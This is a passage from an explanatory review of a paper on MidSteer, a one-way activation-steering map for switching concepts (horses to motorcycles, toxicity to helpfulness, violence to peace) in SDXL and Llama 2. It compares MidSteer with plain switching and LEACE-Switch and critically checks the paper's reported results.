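This is the affine map that changes the covariance with the label from u to −u with the least movement. But it still turns each concept into the other, and its derivation assumes that every input belongs to one of the two concepts, which is not true of pictures of cows.

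### A map that works in one direction

MidSteer, the method that gives the paper its name, uses separate labels for the source and the target. Let u be the covariance of the activations with the source label (horse) and v their covariance with the target label (motorcycle). After the map, the covariance with the source label should equal v. The solution with the least movement is

x′ = x + β (v − u)(uᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

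with β = 1. The fraction is the same as in LEACE, so it measures only how much of the source is present. If the source and target are equally common in the data, v − u points from the average horse to the average motorcycle, like a CAA vector made from those two groups. MidSteer adds it in proportion to the amount of horse, and at β = 1 the average horse lands exactly on the average motorcycle.

In the example with standardised activations, MidSteer turns (a, b) into (0, a + b). The average horse moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the average motorcycle stays at (0, 2). A cow that slightly resembles a horse moves from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), so it gains a small motorcycle component. The reflection would move the cow to the same place, so the one-way map leaves the target in place but still changes other concepts that resemble the source.

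The source label must have some covariance with the activations, or the formula divides by zero. MidSteer also needs examples of things other than the two concepts to work in only one direction. If every picture showed either a horse or a motorcycle, v would equal −u and the formula would become LEACE-Switch. If v is zero, the formula becomes LEACE. The constraint doesn't specify what happens to the target. Motorcycles are unchanged in the example because they have no horse component by this measure, but that isn't guaranteed in a real model.

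The researchers estimated u and v from 1,000 prompts per concept and Σ from 50,000 general prompts, though a test on Llama 2 suggested that about 5,000 would have been enough. Σ can be reused for every concept in the same model, and estimating it took less than 15 minutes for SANA. Like CASteer's unclipped rule, the finished map can be merged into the model's weights.

### Horses into motorcycles

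The table compares the three methods on SDXL at the strengths given by their formulas, β = 2 for the first two and β = 1 for MidSteer. The first two columns of numbers are CLIP scores for pictures generated from prompts for a horse. The other columns are FIDs between steered and unsteered pictures of other subjects.

| Method | Horse score | Motorcycle score | Motorcycles | Cows | Dogs | Legislators |
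|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Plain switching | 52.1 | 69.5 | 212.4 | 42.7 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 207.6 | 25.2 | 20.8 | 28.2 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 27.2 |

Plain switching, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. The first two also turned motorcycles into horses, while MidSteer hardly changed motorcycles because its formula is one-way. LEACE-Switch protected cows and dogs almost as well as MidSteer did, so most of that protection came from the adjustment for correlations. Legislators changed slightly more with MidSteer than with plain switching, even though MidSteer minimises the average movement.

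At higher strengths, MidSteer also converted the cows. At β = 2, the CLIP score for cows fell from 72.7 to 65.9, and at β = 3, pictures requested as cows scored higher for "motorcycle" (66.7) than for "cow" (51.0). Steering this strongly was unnecessary, since the horses had already become motorcycles at β = 1. Plain switching has less room for error, since cows started to turn into motorcycles at β = 2.5, only a quarter above its prescribed strength.

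MidSteer's advantage was smaller when SDXL switched Snoopy to Mickey Mouse. At β = 1.5, it replaced Snoopy about as well as plain switching did at β = 2. It changed requested pictures of Mickey much less (an FID of 34.8 against 72.3) and pictures of dogs less (25.9 against 40.6). But it changed pictures of SpongeBob more (42.7 against 33.5), legislators more (29.1 against 21.1) and Pikachu slightly more. Adjusting for correlations therefore doesn't protect every other subject, and the paper's description of MidSteer as clearly superior is too strong for this pair.

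In Llama 2 7B, MidSteer had no visible effect at the prescribed strength, β = 1. GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, scored replies to questions about horses 9.7 out of 10 for horses and 0.1 for motorcycles. At β = 3 these scores were 0.1 and 9.5, and replies to questions about motorcycles still scored 9.8 for motorcycles, compared with 4.4 under plain switching at the same strength. MidSteer is clearly better here, but at β = 3 the covariance with the source label becomes 3v − 2u instead of v, so the map no longer solves the original problem.

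Stronger steering again affected similar subjects. Switching chihuahuas to muffins in Llama 2 at β = 5 lowered the score for dogs in replies about dogs from 9.7 to 3.7 with MidSteer, to 7.3 with plain switching and to 9.2 with LEACE-Switch.

### Toxicity and violence

*MidSteer* also tests switches between more abstract concepts. The table shows the results of switching toxicity to helpfulness in Llama 2 7B at β = 5. A classifier scored the toxicity of replies to prompts likely to provoke it, and a reward model scored helpfulness. The last column gives the average score out of 10 on four other subjects: sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics.

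| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain switching | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity most and preserved the other subjects, whereas plain switching damaged the replies without making them less toxic. But helpfulness didn't rise with any method, so MidSteer removed some toxicity without visibly replacing it with helpfulness. Its effect was also irregular, with toxicity rising to 0.388 at β = 1, falling to 0.309 at β = 3 and rising again to 0.330 at β = 4. In Qwen 2.5 14B, MidSteer had no advantage. It lowered toxicity from 0.265 without steering to 0.245 at best, and LEACE-Switch reached 0.244 with the same helpfulness.

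For images, the researchers switched violence to peace in SDXL. These are the results the paper's main table gives for β = 5.

| Method | Violence | Peace | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 71.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain switching | 20.8 | 96.5 | 122.2 |
| LEACE-Switch | 28.2 | 54.5 | 121.6 |
| MidSteer | 6.0 | 94.0 | 134.6 |

According to the paper's text, MidSteer produces the least violence and the most peace, while plain switching either removes less violence or distorts pictures more. The table supports only the claims about violence. At this strength, plain switching had the higher peace score and the lower FID. At β = 3, MidSteer had the higher peace score (90.5 against 74.5) but again had the higher FID (101.5 against 93.6).

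It isn't clear that a higher FID here means more damage, because the paper doesn't specify which pictures it covers. If they include the ones requested as violent, removing the violence would itself raise FID. The appendix lists FIDs for five other concepts, but neither these nor their averages match the figures in the main table. At β = 5 they are:

| Pictures of | Plain switching | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|
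| Peace | 132.8 | 109.1 |
| Calm | 64.4 | 59.4 |
| Nature | 54.6 | 50.4 |
| Sadness | 101.5 | 95.9 |
| Anger | 140.6 | 168.1 |

The appendix also gives CLIP scores for the violence prompts, which rank the methods in the opposite order. At β = 5, MidSteer scored higher for peace (73.5 against 64.3) and slightly higher for violence (52.8 against 51.9). These results therefore don't establish which method is better at replacing violence with peace.

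The separate FIDs are easier to interpret. MidSteer changed pictures of peace less than plain switching did, as a one-way map should, and changed pictures of calm, nature and sadness slightly less. It changed pictures of anger more, probably because anger resembles violence. The CLIP score for peace in the anger pictures rose from 48.8 to 57.8, so MidSteer partly switched anger to peace, much as it had turned cows into motorcycles.
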